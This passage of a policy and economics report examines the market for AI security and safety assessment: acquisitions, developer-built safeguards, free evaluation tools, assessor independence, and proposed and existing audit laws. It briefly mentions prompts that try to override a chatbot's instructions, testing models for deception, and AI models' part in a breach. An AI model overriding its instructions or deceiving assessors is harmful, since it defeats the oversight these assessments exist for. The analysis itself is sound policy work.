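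Security and networking companies made eight of these purchases and AI developers made two. Anaconda, which supplies software to programmers, bought Enkrypt AI to add security and compliance features to its platform, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Anaconda Acquires Enkrypt AI to Expand AI Security and Governance Platform* (2026). The six known prices total at least $1.7 billion, about 24 times the donations METR lined up in the six months to August 2026.

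AI companies are still involved in only a small share of security industry takeovers. SecurityWeek counted 426 in 2025, of which 13 involved AI companies, up from eight in 2024.

### What happened to the products

Security companies have mostly built the start-ups' tools into larger packages. Cisco used Robust Intelligence's technology in AI Defense, and Palo Alto Networks added Protect AI's to Prisma AIRS. The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike buys Fiddler, Dreadnode for reported $495M* (2026) reports that Fiddler's software will become Falcon Observe, which tests agents before launch and records their actions for later audits. CrowdStrike will use Dreadnode's results in another product. Help Net Security's *Fortinet expands AI security portfolio with Virtue AI acquisition* (2026) reports that Fortinet already had an AI filter and bought Virtue AI partly for its automatic testing, which looks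 for new risks after each model update and produces evidence for auditors.

These buyers don't sell frontier models, so they have little reason to favour one developer. Fiddler's software, for example, works with agent tools from Amazon and Google. A bank that changes developers can therefore keep its filter, though it may have to buy more of the security company's package than it wants.

Customers have more to worry about when the buyer is a developer. Promptfoo's software sends a model a set of messages and checks each reply. Deschryver's *Testing AI prompts and comparing models with promptfoo* explains that some checks follow a fixed rule and others rely on an AI model's judgement. The bank could use a fixed rule to catch any reply that contains an account number, and a second model to judge whether a reply about fees is misleading. Customers can run the same tests on several vendors'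 models, and RTTNews' *OpenAI Acquires Cybersecurity Startup Promptfoo To Boost AI Agent Security* (2026) notes that they use Promptfoo to compare models including Anthropic's and Google's.

OpenAI was therefore buying a tool that companies use to decide whether to buy its products. When it announced the deal, OpenAI (2026) said that more than a quarter of Fortune 500 companies trusted Promptfoo's tools. It planned to build the tests into Frontier, its platform for running AI agents, and to keep developing Promptfoo's free version. Anyone can read the free version's code, so OpenAI would find it hard to hide a test rigged against Claude. The more realistic danger seems to be that OpenAI could neglect the free version and add tests for new attacks to Frontier first.

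A developer can also cut off a firm that a competitor is buying. In June 2026 OpenAI agreed to buy Ona, which runs AI agents inside a company's own cloud. Before the sale was complete, Anthropic told Ona that it would end Ona's access to Anthropic models within the week because of the planned purchase. Ona moved its customers' automated tasks to the closest OpenAI model. Customers with their own Anthropic accounts could carry on for the time being, but Ona advised them to switch. Ona is not a safety firm. But a testing firm that lost access in the same way could no longer use its own account to compare that developer's models with others.

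Anthropic's purchase of Opaque Systems removed an independent supplier from the small market for verification tools. Opaque ran AI on sensitive data inside protected hardware. It had recently begun to offer what it called "cryptographic evidence of what ran, where it ran, and under which policies" (Dumitrescu, *Romanian co-founded tech company Opaque acquired by Anthropic*). Intel Capital, one of its investors, had valued it at $300 million and named Anthropic and Accenture among its customers and partners (*OPAQUE Raises $24M Series B at $300M Valuation to Advance Confidential AI*). Opaque's team is joining Anthropic (Infosecurity Magazine, *Cybersecurity M&A Roundup*, 2026). The company is moving towards closure (三村, *Anthropic、機密AI企業Opaque Systemsの技術・人材を獲得*, 2026), so its other customers will probably need a new supplier.

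The bank could still benefit if Anthropic used this expertise to prove which model was answering the bank's customers. The bank would then want someone outside Anthropic to check the software that produced the proof.

### Safeguards that come with the model

Developers and cloud companies also build safeguards themselves. Microsoft applies content filters by default to the OpenAI models it hosts, and its Prompt Shields feature looks for messages that try to override a chatbot's instructions. Amazon charges for a similar service, Bedrock Guardrails, which customers can also use with models hosted elsewhere. OpenAI lets its customers check text for harmful content for free.

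In June 2026 Anthropic made monitoring a condition of using its most capable models, announcing that it would keep all prompts and replies for 30 days to look for new kinds of cyberattack. This drew objections from customers who were used to having their data deleted immediately. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) describes the compromise the company worked out with more than 100 of them, in which the data stays in cloud storage that the customer controls.

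Anthropic released an early version in late November. In *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, Metz explains that Anthropic's software occasionally scans the stored data for 15 minutes at a time. If it finds something suspicious, Anthropic and the customer receive an alert, but only the customer can read the messages. Anthropic expects any fees for this to be "immaterial" compared with the cost of the storage.

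An independent firm would struggle to compete with a safeguard that customers must accept to use the model. But this safeguard meets only part of the bank's needs. It is meant to detect sophisticated misuse, such as an attacker using stolen passwords. An occasional scan can't stop a chatbot from revealing a customer's balance. Preventing that requires a filter that acts before the reply goes out. Fiddler says its filter adds less than 80 milliseconds to each request (Deutscher, 2026, *CrowdStrike to acquire cybersecurity startups Fiddler AI, Dreadnode for reported $495M*).

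Developers can also enter businesses that depend on experts' time. In May 2026 OpenAI launched a $4 billion company that sends engineers to help customers use its models, starting with 150 from a London consultancy it had bought. Tech Trenches' *When Your Vendor Becomes Your Competitor* complains that independent engineering firms now compete with a subsidiary of their own supplier, which learns of OpenAI's plans before they do. A consultancy that tests banks' chatbots could be in the same position.

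### Free test software

The UK's AI Security Institute released Inspect, a free program for running evaluations, in May 2024. An assessor supplies the tasks and decides how to score them. Inspect then runs the tasks on almost any developer's model and records each step. METR has adopted Inspect in place of software it had built.

Anthropic followed in October 2025 with Petri, which automates more of the work. The user describes a situation in a few sentences, such as the tested model finding evidence of fraud at the company it works for. One AI model simulates the people and tools in a long conversation with the tested model, and another scores the transcript. In its first trial, Anthropic used Petri to test 14 frontier models on 111 such descriptions.

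Free software mainly saves assessors money. If it cut $1.2 million from the supplier's $4.8 million fixed costs in the earlier example, each of the six clients would pay $200,000 less. Assessors can still charge for writing secret tasks and judging the results. However, an assessor that relied on Petri's published descriptions would be using Anthropic's ideas about what to look for, and any developer could train its models to behave well in the situations described.

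A free rival is more dangerous for a firm that sells filters. Suppose 500 large companies each value a good filter at $20,000 and pay an independent firm $10,000 for it, while 9,500 small companies find it too expensive. A developer then releases a basic filter for free, which is worth $1,000 to each small company. Half of the large companies value the free filter at $12,000 and switch to it, because they gain only $10,000 from the paid filter after subtracting its price. The other half value the free filter at $5,000 and keep paying for the better one.

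The small companies gain $9.5 million, and the large ones that switch gain $0.5 million. But the independent firm's revenue falls from $5 million to $2.5 million. If it has fixed costs of $4 million, it closes, and the 250 customers that preferred its filter are each $5,000 worse off, or $1.25 million in total. The free filter does far more good than harm in this example, but the companies that lose are the ones with the most to fear from an attack, and one fewer group of specialists is looking for attacks that the developer has missed.

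### Evidence from online shops and phone apps

Economists have measured the effects of platform entry in other markets. *Competing with Complementors* (Zhu and Liu, 2018) examines Amazon, which sells some products itself and lets outside firms sell others. In June 2013 Zhu and Liu collected data on 163,853 products that only outside firms were selling on Amazon. Ten months later Amazon had begun to sell 4,852 of them, or 3%. It was more likely to choose products with high sales and good reviews, and less likely to choose those whose sellers had to answer many customer questions.

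Zhu and Liu compared each product that Amazon had started selling itself with a similar one that it hadn't. Shipping was $1.84 cheaper for the products Amazon sold, and their sales rank was 57% lower, which means higher sales because the bestseller ranks first. The original sellers were 6 percentage points more likely to have dropped them. Affected sellers also reduced their total range on Amazon by 24.1% compared with other sellers. The higher sales include Amazon's own, so a bigger market didn't necessarily help the firms that had built it. Amazon chose which products to sell, so a hidden difference between the products could explain some of these results. Zhu and Liu calculate that such a difference would have to change the odds of Amazon selling a product by at least 30% to make any of the main effects disappear.

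Firms may react before the platform owner enters their market. Wen and Zhu (2019), in *Threat of platform-owner entry and complementor responses*, studied Android developers who had reason to expect competition from Google because Apple had just released a similar product on the iPhone. Google had entered the same field in 84% of 31 such cases, usually after Apple. They looked at three of these cases: flashlights, podcasts and a feature that locks a phone to one app. Developers under threat reduced innovation on the affected apps by 5.1% and raised their prices by 1.8%. They updated their other apps 4% more and released 3% to 10% more new ones.

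Developers whose threatened apps were already popular instead increased innovation on them by 7.8%. Wen and Zhu had predicted this, reasoning that such developers want to be strong competitors if Google stays out and attractive takeover targets if it enters the market.

When a platform owner enters a market, it sometimes enlarges it. *Sherlocking* (Leyden, 2026) studied 22 occasions between 2016 and 2021 when Apple released an app or iPhone feature that competed with outside developers, using similar Android apps for comparison. The number of new competitors fell by about 22%, but existing apps were no more likely to disappear, and they received new ratings faster, which suggests that more people were using them. Those gains went to apps that differed from Apple's product and faded for its closest competitors.

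Many existing apps also began to charge, even though Apple's product was free. The share of free apps fell by 7.6 percentage points in markets where Apple built the feature into the phone's operating system, but barely changed where Apple released a separate app. Leyden stresses that the markets varied widely and that many showed no effect.

Other research is similarly mixed. Foerderer, Kude and colleagues (2016), in *Does Platform Owner's Entry Crowd Out Innovation*, suggest that entry could encourage outside firms because they might race to keep up, or because the platform owner's product might draw attention to the whole category. Leyden reports that their study of Google Photos found more innovation among competing photography apps, and that the extra attention explained it. Jamison, Tęcza and Wang (2023), in *Effects of platforms' entry into own marketplace*, found that Apple's entries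 helped outside developers, but found less favourable results for Google. Sellers on the Chinese retailer JD.com had higher revenue where it competed with them, but UCLA Anderson Review cautions that JD.com had newly entered only 18 products, too few to show that its entry caused the increase.

The broader pattern probably applies to AI, though the exact percentages won't, because a bank choosing security software has more at stake than someone downloading a flashlight app. Many companies could learn from using a free basic filter that they need one, and some could then pay for something better. An independent filter that does almost the same job as the free one is in the weakest position. Amazon's choices also suggest that products requiring a lot of work with each customer are safer from this kind of competition, though OpenAI's move into engineering services shows that this protection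 is limited.

Working with several platforms also helps. *Competing with the platform* (Kapacinskaite, 2024) examines how developers responded when Apple released its Files app in 2017. Those who also sold on Android could move their efforts there, while those who depended on Apple had to work harder on the affected apps. A firm whose tests run on every developer's models has a similar advantage over one that supports only OpenAI's.

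### What a developer can't absorb

A filter blocks the same attacks no matter who owns it. Test software can also stay useful after a developer buys it, as long as customers can inspect it and run it themselves. But an evaluator's opinion of a developer loses much of its value once that developer owns the evaluator, because the opinion is no longer independent.

Suppose the bank believes that 20% of models have a serious fault. An independent assessor misses a fault 20% of the time and never reports one that isn't there. After a clean report, the chance of a fault falls to:

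*(0.2 × 0.2) ÷ (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8) = 4.8%*

Now suppose the developer buys the assessor. The same people run the same tests, but the bank suspects that the developer would suppress half of the bad findings. On that assumption, a faulty model would get a clean report 60% of the time, and a model with a clean report would have a 13% chance of being faulty. If the bank expected the developer to suppress every bad finding, that chance would be 20%, the same as before the report.

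OpenAI still needed outside assessors after it announced the Promptfoo deal. Eight months later it signed the agreements with its four assessors, and ITPro reports that OpenAI linked these agreements to its promises under the White House accord.

A developer could still weaken outside assessment by buying an assessor to get its staff. The researchers might do better work inside the company, with full access to its models. But so few groups offer each kind of test that other developers could lose the only one able to test their models for deception. A security company or consultancy would be a safer owner if it had no large business with the developers being assessed. Accenture, which owns Faculty and promotes Claude to its clients, doesn't meet that condition.

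### Takeovers as a reward for founders

The prospect of a sale attracts investors to safety work who might otherwise put their money elsewhere. Suppose a fund invests $5 million in each of ten AI testing start-ups and keeps a fifth of each. Seven fail, two sell for $95 million each and one sells for $400 million. The fund receives $118 million for its $50 million. Without the largest sale it would receive $38 million, and a fund that expected that wouldn't have backed any of the ten. These prices are realistic. Fiddler had raised $100 million in total before CrowdStrike's offer of about $400 million, and Dreadnode had raised $14 million in its 2025 funding round, according to The Vanguard USA.

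A takeover can also bring a good tool to more people. Promptfoo's co-founder Ian Webster said joining OpenAI would let the team speed up its work. If OpenAI offers the tests to every company that builds agents on Frontier, many will run tests they would never have bought separately. Without a buyer, a start-up with a good product but few customers might close.

The same reward encourages founders to build what large companies want to buy. Almost all of the firms in the table sold tools for protecting or managing business systems, and none was mainly an independent assessor of frontier developers. An investor who hopes for a sale to a developer has little reason to fund an assessor that would lose most of its value once the developer owned it. Independent assessors can raise money from other sources, as METR has, but much less of it.

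Takeovers may also discourage newcomers. *The entry-deterring effects of synergies in complementor acquisitions* (2024) points out that research has concentrated on purchases by platform owners, although the firms that build on a platform buy one another far more often. CrowdStrike and its competitors are buyers of this kind. A new filter company must now persuade the bank to choose it over a feature in a package the bank already uses. But founders also see from each sale what they could earn, so the number of start-ups could rise or fall.

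The most serious objection is that for-profit assessors hoping to sell themselves to a developer may be lenient with it. In the earlier example based on DeAngelo's argument, reporting a fault could cost an assessor $1 million in future profit from one client. If the assessor's founders also saw a 10% chance that this developer would buy the firm for $400 million, they would have another $40 million to lose on average. The possible sale would give them a strong reason to be lenient even if they had never charged the developer a fee.

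An assessor could commit in its founding documents never to sell itself to a company it assesses. METR has much of this protection because it is a nonprofit, with no shareholders who could profit from a sale. A for-profit firm that made the commitment would probably raise less money, since it would have ruled out some of its richest potential buyers.

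## Licensed verifiers and compulsory audits

A government can protect an assessor's independence more firmly than a promise in the assessor's founding documents can. It can require developers to buy assessments, give assessors a right to see the evidence, and revoke the licence of an assessor that is too lenient with a client. These rules also affect which firms can afford to enter the market and how many firms the market can support.

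### Regulatory markets

The best-known plan for licensed assessors comes from the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who first published the idea in 2019 and develop it in *Regulatory Markets* (2026). They think legislators cannot write detailed technical rules for AI fast enough. Standards bodies such as ISO are no substitute, because most of their committee members work for companies that will use the standards. The public has little say, even when a standard deals with a political question such as what counts as discrimination. Hadfield and Clark paid about $2,500 for the fourteen AI standards that ISO had produced by mid-2022, and the licence forbade them to share the text.

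In a *regulatory market*, the government sets the goals and private firms work out how to reach them:

1. The government chooses a result, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars.
2. Private regulators apply for licences by showing that their methods achieve it.
3. Every company that makes such cars must buy the services of a licensed regulator, but it can choose which one and can switch.
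4. The government measures the results and can suspend or revoke the licence of a regulator whose clients fall short.

A private regulator could write rules for its clients, fine them for violations, or build software that monitors their systems constantly. Competition should push it to regulate cheaply and to invent better tools. The licence is meant to stop it from competing by being lenient.

Hadfield and Clark also apply the plan to frontier models that might help someone make a biological weapon. The government would set a date by which developers must hire a licensed testing firm. A group of experts would license only firms whose work justified high confidence that a model gave would-be terrorists no significant help. The experts would define "high confidence" and revise that definition as they learned more. Hadfield and Clark expect that nonprofits now doing such tests would attract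 larger donations or turn into start-ups.

### Thin competition, capture and weak oversight

A government can judge a regulator by its record when accidents are common, as they are with cars, but not when the disasters it is meant to prevent rarely happen. Suppose a careful regulator leaves each developer with a 1% chance of a catastrophe each year, and a careless one leaves a 2% chance. If each oversees six developers for five years, the careful regulator has a 74% chance of a clean record and the careless one has a 55% chance. The government would therefore have to judge both by their methods, as the expert group would. If the experts misjudged those methods, regulators could compete by cutting corners after all.

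Hadfield and Clark accept that competition may fail where only two or three companies develop a particular type of AI. For competition to work, each regulator needs several clients and must risk losing them. Regulators might also collude, or one might grow too large to challenge. Hadfield and Clark suggest competition law, limits on market share and rules that make switching easier. These remedies could work in a large market, but they can't create more developers. If no regulator could serve more than a third of six developers, the market would need at least three regulators, each with at most two clients to cover its fixed costs.

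Private regulators might also help their clients cheat. Hadfield and Clark reply that a government would find it easier to watch five or ten regulators than 1,000 companies, and that regulators would have reason to expose rivals that cheat. This is a good argument for companies like the regional bank, since thousands of them use AI, but a much weaker one for frontier developers, who may not outnumber the regulators. A regulator that exposed a rival could also annoy a developer it hoped to win as a client.

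The plan still depends on a government that is willing to discipline the private regulators. Hadfield and Clark cite the credit rating agencies, which before 2008 were legally protected from liability for their errors and had no formal government oversight, and Boeing, whose supervision was underfunded. They also warn that politicians might start dictating technical details after a well-publicised accident, which would give companies less reason to cooperate with private regulators.

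### The FRONTIER Act's two services

Three Republican and three Democratic legislators are sponsoring a US bill that contains a version of this plan (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). They introduced it on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its models' part in the Hugging Face breach. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would create demand for two services, the second of which would be provided by licensed *independent verification organisations* (IVOs).

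| | Annual audit | Ongoing assessment by an IVO |
|---|---|---|
| Who must buy it | Developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending |
| Main question | Did the developer follow its own safety framework? | Is the framework good enough? |
| Who may do it | Any competent third party | Holders of a Commerce Department licence |
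| Reports | Once a year | At least every six months |
| Payment | Must not depend on the findings | Left to later regulations |
| Protection from lawsuits | None | Broad |

The amounts cover the previous three years and include affiliated companies. Developers above the higher thresholds would need both services.

Besides testing models, an IVO would have to judge whether a developer had reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it. Catastrophic risk broadly means the risk that a model helps to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Hadfield and Clark wanted governments to make this sort of choice. Under the bill, each licence applicant would propose its own measures, and a Commerce Department official would decide whether they were adequate.

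### How its rules would shape the market

The thresholds would spare start-ups the cost of compulsory audits but leave IVOs with very few customers. The requirements would apply only to developers above both the revenue and spending thresholds. A company with no large affiliate could spend $12 billion on a powerful model for its own use, sell almost nothing, and need neither an IVO nor an audit. Officials could raise the thresholds but not lower them, even if cheaper training let a smaller company build an equally dangerous model.

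The duty to hire an IVO would begin a year after the government licensed the first one with room for a client, so it would never begin if no organisation qualified. This rule gives assessors a strong reason to apply early, but if only one qualified, it could have a monopoly, and developers might all have to hire it, whatever it charged.

A licensed independent verification organization (IVO) would get much better access than most assessors have now. Developers would have to provide the records, systems and staff it reasonably needed, or face fines of up to $1 million a day. OpenAI would find it hard to justify limiting an IVO to a list of approved employees, as it does with Apollo. Developers could set security rules, but the IVO would have to report any serious limits on its work. A small assessor could therefore enter the market without first gaining METR's bargaining power.

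Banning payment by results would stop a developer from promising its annual auditor a bonus for a clean report, but not from hiring a different auditor the next year, which is the main threat in a market where the audited company pays. The bill also bars the developer and auditor from having a financial interest in each other, but it doesn't specify whether this would cover a joint sales business like Accenture's with Anthropic.

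The bill leaves IVOs' pay and conflicts of interest to regulations, but it requires applicants to show that they are independent of the AI industry. An organisation that assessed only the largest developers might get all its income from that industry. Regulators would have to decide whether fees count against independence, and their decision could exclude either paid specialists or large consultancies. METR takes no fees, but it would have to account for the free computing credit it gets from developers.

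*Subcontracting* would help specialists to enter. A group like SecureBio could test for biological risks without also learning to judge a developer's management, and it could work for several IVOs. Suppose six developers each need two reports a year, and a biology team has fixed costs of $4.8 million a year plus $200,000 per report. The average cost per report would be $1.4 million if three IVOs each kept their own team, but $600,000 if they shared one subcontractor.

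The saving would come with greater concentration. If three IVOs used the same subcontractor for biology tests, a fault in its test would affect all three assessments, so the public would not be getting three independent opinions. Each IVO would remain fully responsible for its own assessment, which would give it reason to check the subcontractor's work. Specialists might also come to depend on a few large firms that held the licences.

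The threat of losing a licence could make IVOs more careful. If a client's models turned out to be inadequately protected, the government would have to revoke the IVO's licence unless the IVO had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate fix that the developer ignored. An IVO would therefore have good reason to report every weakness it found, which might make serious warnings hard to spot among minor ones.

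Revoking a license is hard when there are few suppliers. The collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen in 2002, after the Enron scandal, reduced the number of very large accounting firms from five to four. Three years later, KPMG admitted criminal wrongdoing over tax shelters, but American prosecutors agreed to defer prosecution, and many observers thought this was partly for fear of leaving only three firms. A government with only two IVOs would have even more reason to hesitate. The bill allows the regulations to include milder corrective action.

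IVOs would also be immune from most lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they had assessed. People could sue only over death or serious injury, and only with clear and convincing evidence that the IVO's wilful misconduct had caused it. A business that lost $1 billion because an IVO had been careless could not recover any of that money from the IVO.

Without some protection, few small assessors could risk taking the work, since one claim could exceed everything they would ever earn. But immunity removes a reason to be careful, and credit rating agencies had similar protection before 2008. The U.S. House of Representatives bill relies on licensing instead of the threat of lawsuits. It sets fines for developers but none for an IVO that lies in a report. It also doesn't clearly state whether subcontractors would share the immunity. If they don't, specialists would face a legal risk that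 the larger firms hiring them would not.

Two provisions would help the government find out whether the system was working. The Commerce Department could order an extra assessment to reproduce an IVO's findings, similar to the re-checks that exposed false pollution readings in Gujarat. Such checks could make IVOs much more careful, but the bill doesn't require them or set a number. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, would also report each year on how many IVOs there were, whether they could meet demand, what kept others out and how independent they were. Its reports could lead Congress to change the rules, but they wouldn't themselves limit any IVO's market share.

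### A bill that is running out of time

The FRONTIER Act appears unlikely to pass in its present form. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the bill was with the House Energy and Commerce Committee and that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. There was no sign of a hearing or a vote by early December. If the bill doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

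Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, with at least 259 seats in the House (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Keith expects the Democrat Frank Pallone to take over the House Energy and Commerce Committee (*Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections*, 2026). The law firm Crowell & Moring sees support in both parties for compulsory safety rules, but warns that divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

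The main dispute is over state law. As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in areas including outside audits. On 19 November its Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, published an outline that would let states keep stricter rules, but no new bill text had appeared by 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, is drafting a testing and auditing bill that would also allow stricter state laws. Under a single national rule, one report would suffice nationwide. Stricter state rules would create more work for assessors, though some of it might duplicate a federal assessor's work.

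### Legal rewards in the states and a duty in Europe

Some states have considered rewarding developers that volunteer for certification. Connecticut went furthest in the spring of 2026, with a multi-year pilot that lets its consumer protection department approve up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs). AI Frontiers reports that their certificates would help a company defend itself in court but would not protect it completely. The limit could leave each IVO with enough clients to survive, but once five were approved, a better assessor would have to wait.

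Like the threat of liability, a legal advantage can give developers a reason to buy an audit. They would then want the cheapest certificate that a court would accept, so the scheme would still need officials who could recognise a poor one.

California's SB 813 offered developers a larger reward, protection from some lawsuits, if they met the standards of a private body accredited by the state's attorney general. AI Frontiers reports that the bill failed this session, whereas CalMatters' bill tracker recorded it as enacted in September 2026. Assessors would need to confirm the bill's status and final wording before deciding whether to enter this market.

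California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, is less demanding. Large developers don't have to hire outside assessors, but they must explain how they use them and disclose how far outsiders took part in assessing a new model's risks. An earlier draft would have required annual audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement. The law may still create some demand, since a developer that used no outside assessors would have to say so publicly.

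The EU's *code of practice for general-purpose AI*, published in July 2025, comes closer to requiring developers to buy outside evaluations. Developers that sign its safety chapter promise to have qualified outsiders test their most capable models for each major risk, in addition to their own tests. They can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they searched properly for a qualified evaluator and found none. The code's example of a proper search is a public call lasting 20 working days. A shortage of evaluators could therefore excuse developers from outside testing, though they would have to allow for the extra uncertainty in their own risk assessment.

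The code also asks developers to give some outside evaluators free access after a model's launch, and not to retaliate against those who test it in good faith. This provides some of the safe harbour that Brundage and colleagues want. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and xAI signed the safety chapter, but Meta refused. Meta still has to comply with the EU's AI Act, so it must show in another way that it manages the same risks.

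### The White House accord

For American developers, the most immediate source of demand is a one-page agreement. On 29 September 2026, leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. xAI is part of SpaceX, which the government now lists as the signatory. National Law Review describes the four layers of checks in the accord:

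- Each company monitors its models for dangers such as hacking and help with biological weapons.
- An internal team checks that these controls work.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator checks them too.
- A committee of independent board members reads the results and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The government announced the first deadlines on 3 December. By the end of the month, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for setting up its controls. Minimum internal standards for the controls should follow by 31 January 2027. The companies will also "aim" to have their board committees meet by then to review compliance, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

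Under this timetable, an auditor hired in December might have no agreed minimum standards to check the company against until the end of January. Stan (2026) points out in *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* that the auditor also has no deadline for finishing.

The accord leaves most of the important terms to the companies. National Law Review notes that it doesn't define independence, set qualifications for auditors, or specify how they should test or what they should report. No agency supervises the companies, and they face no penalty for breaking their promises. A developer could hire a friendly consultancy for two weeks, publish nothing and still claim to have complied.

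The short deadline may favour large firms. METR is small and already working at OpenAI and Anthropic, so companies that still need an auditor may turn to consultancies that can assemble a team quickly. Those firms would then have experience and contacts inside the developers when a law or a stricter standard arrived.

Supporters of regulation don't want audits to depend on voluntary promises. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, founded by Miles Brundage, wants compulsory audits for every frontier developer, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). The accord itself suggests its steps might one day become law. But earlier laws show that requiring audits can still lead to very little auditing.

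### New York City's hiring audits

Since July 2023, New York City has required employers to have certain hiring software audited every year by an independent auditor. They must publish a summary and tell candidates that they use the software. The auditor compares how often the software selects people of different sexes and races. If it selects 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the *impact ratio* for women is:

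*30% ÷ 50% = 0.6*

A federal guideline treats a ratio below 0.8 as possible evidence of discrimination. The city's law sets no minimum, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.6 has met its duty to audit, though it may be breaking other anti-discrimination laws.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues worked with 155 student investigators, who searched for audit reports and notices to candidates from 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 and notices from 13. The rest may not have broken the law, because the law covers only software that plays a large part in a hiring decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs does. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer uses no such software, thinks the law doesn't apply or is ignoring it. Wright and colleagues call this situation *null compliance*.

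Publishing nothing can also be safer for an employer, because rejected candidates could use a published ratio of 0.6 in a lawsuit. Fines can reach $1,500 for each day of use after the first violation, or about $375,000 over 250 working days. But if the chance of being caught is 1%, the expected fine is about $3,750, which may be less than the cost of an audit.

The city did little to raise that chance. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city had enforced the law. The city had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors found at least 17 possible cases at the same companies. The auditors also made test calls about hiring software to the city's helpline, and three-quarters of them didn't reach the right department.

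The law gave small specialists such as BABL AI and Holistic AI a standard product to sell. The calculation is simple, and the auditor can repeat it for many clients. The market could have included thousands of employers, but it stayed small because few of them acted as if they had to buy an audit.

The FRONTIER Act would avoid part of this problem. Its thresholds are financial, and the government would publish a list of the large developers that had registered. Outsiders would know which developers were supposed to have an audit report and could easily notice if one was missing.

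### Audits of Europe's largest platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) already requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. The European Commission publishes a list of these services. The audit covers matters such as how the service handles illegal content and assesses risks to users. The service must then adopt the auditor's recommendations or explain why not, and publish the report. The first large set of reports appeared in late 2024.

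The quality of those audits is harder to judge. The DSA requires platforms to take "reasonable" measures against many risks, but the first auditors had no settled benchmarks for this and often relied on the platform's own definitions. An auditor could then confirm that a platform had followed its procedure without showing that the procedure protected anyone. The FRONTIER Act's annual audit could have the same weakness, which is why the bill has IVOs judge the framework itself.

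The Commission still had to investigate for itself. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million over misleading account verification, its advertising archive and researchers' access to data. It had opened that case two years earlier, before the first audit reports appeared.

Large accounting firms won most of the first audits. Ernst & Young audited Google and Meta, whose financial accounts it also audits, and KPMG audited TikTok. FTI Consulting, another large firm, audited X. Holistic AI, one of the small specialists from the New York market, audited Wikipedia. The DSA allows the firm that audits a platform's accounts to do this audit too, but it bars any auditor from having sold the platform related consulting services in the previous year and from auditing it for more than ten years in a row.

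Large accounting firms already know how large companies keep their records, and they can send in a big team at short notice. Both advantages would help them in the FRONTIER Act's annual audit, which mainly checks whether a developer followed its own procedures. An IVO would also need people who could tell whether a model had a hidden dangerous ability. A large accounting firm might still win an IVO licence, but it would probably have to subcontract the hardest tests to the specialists who do them now.
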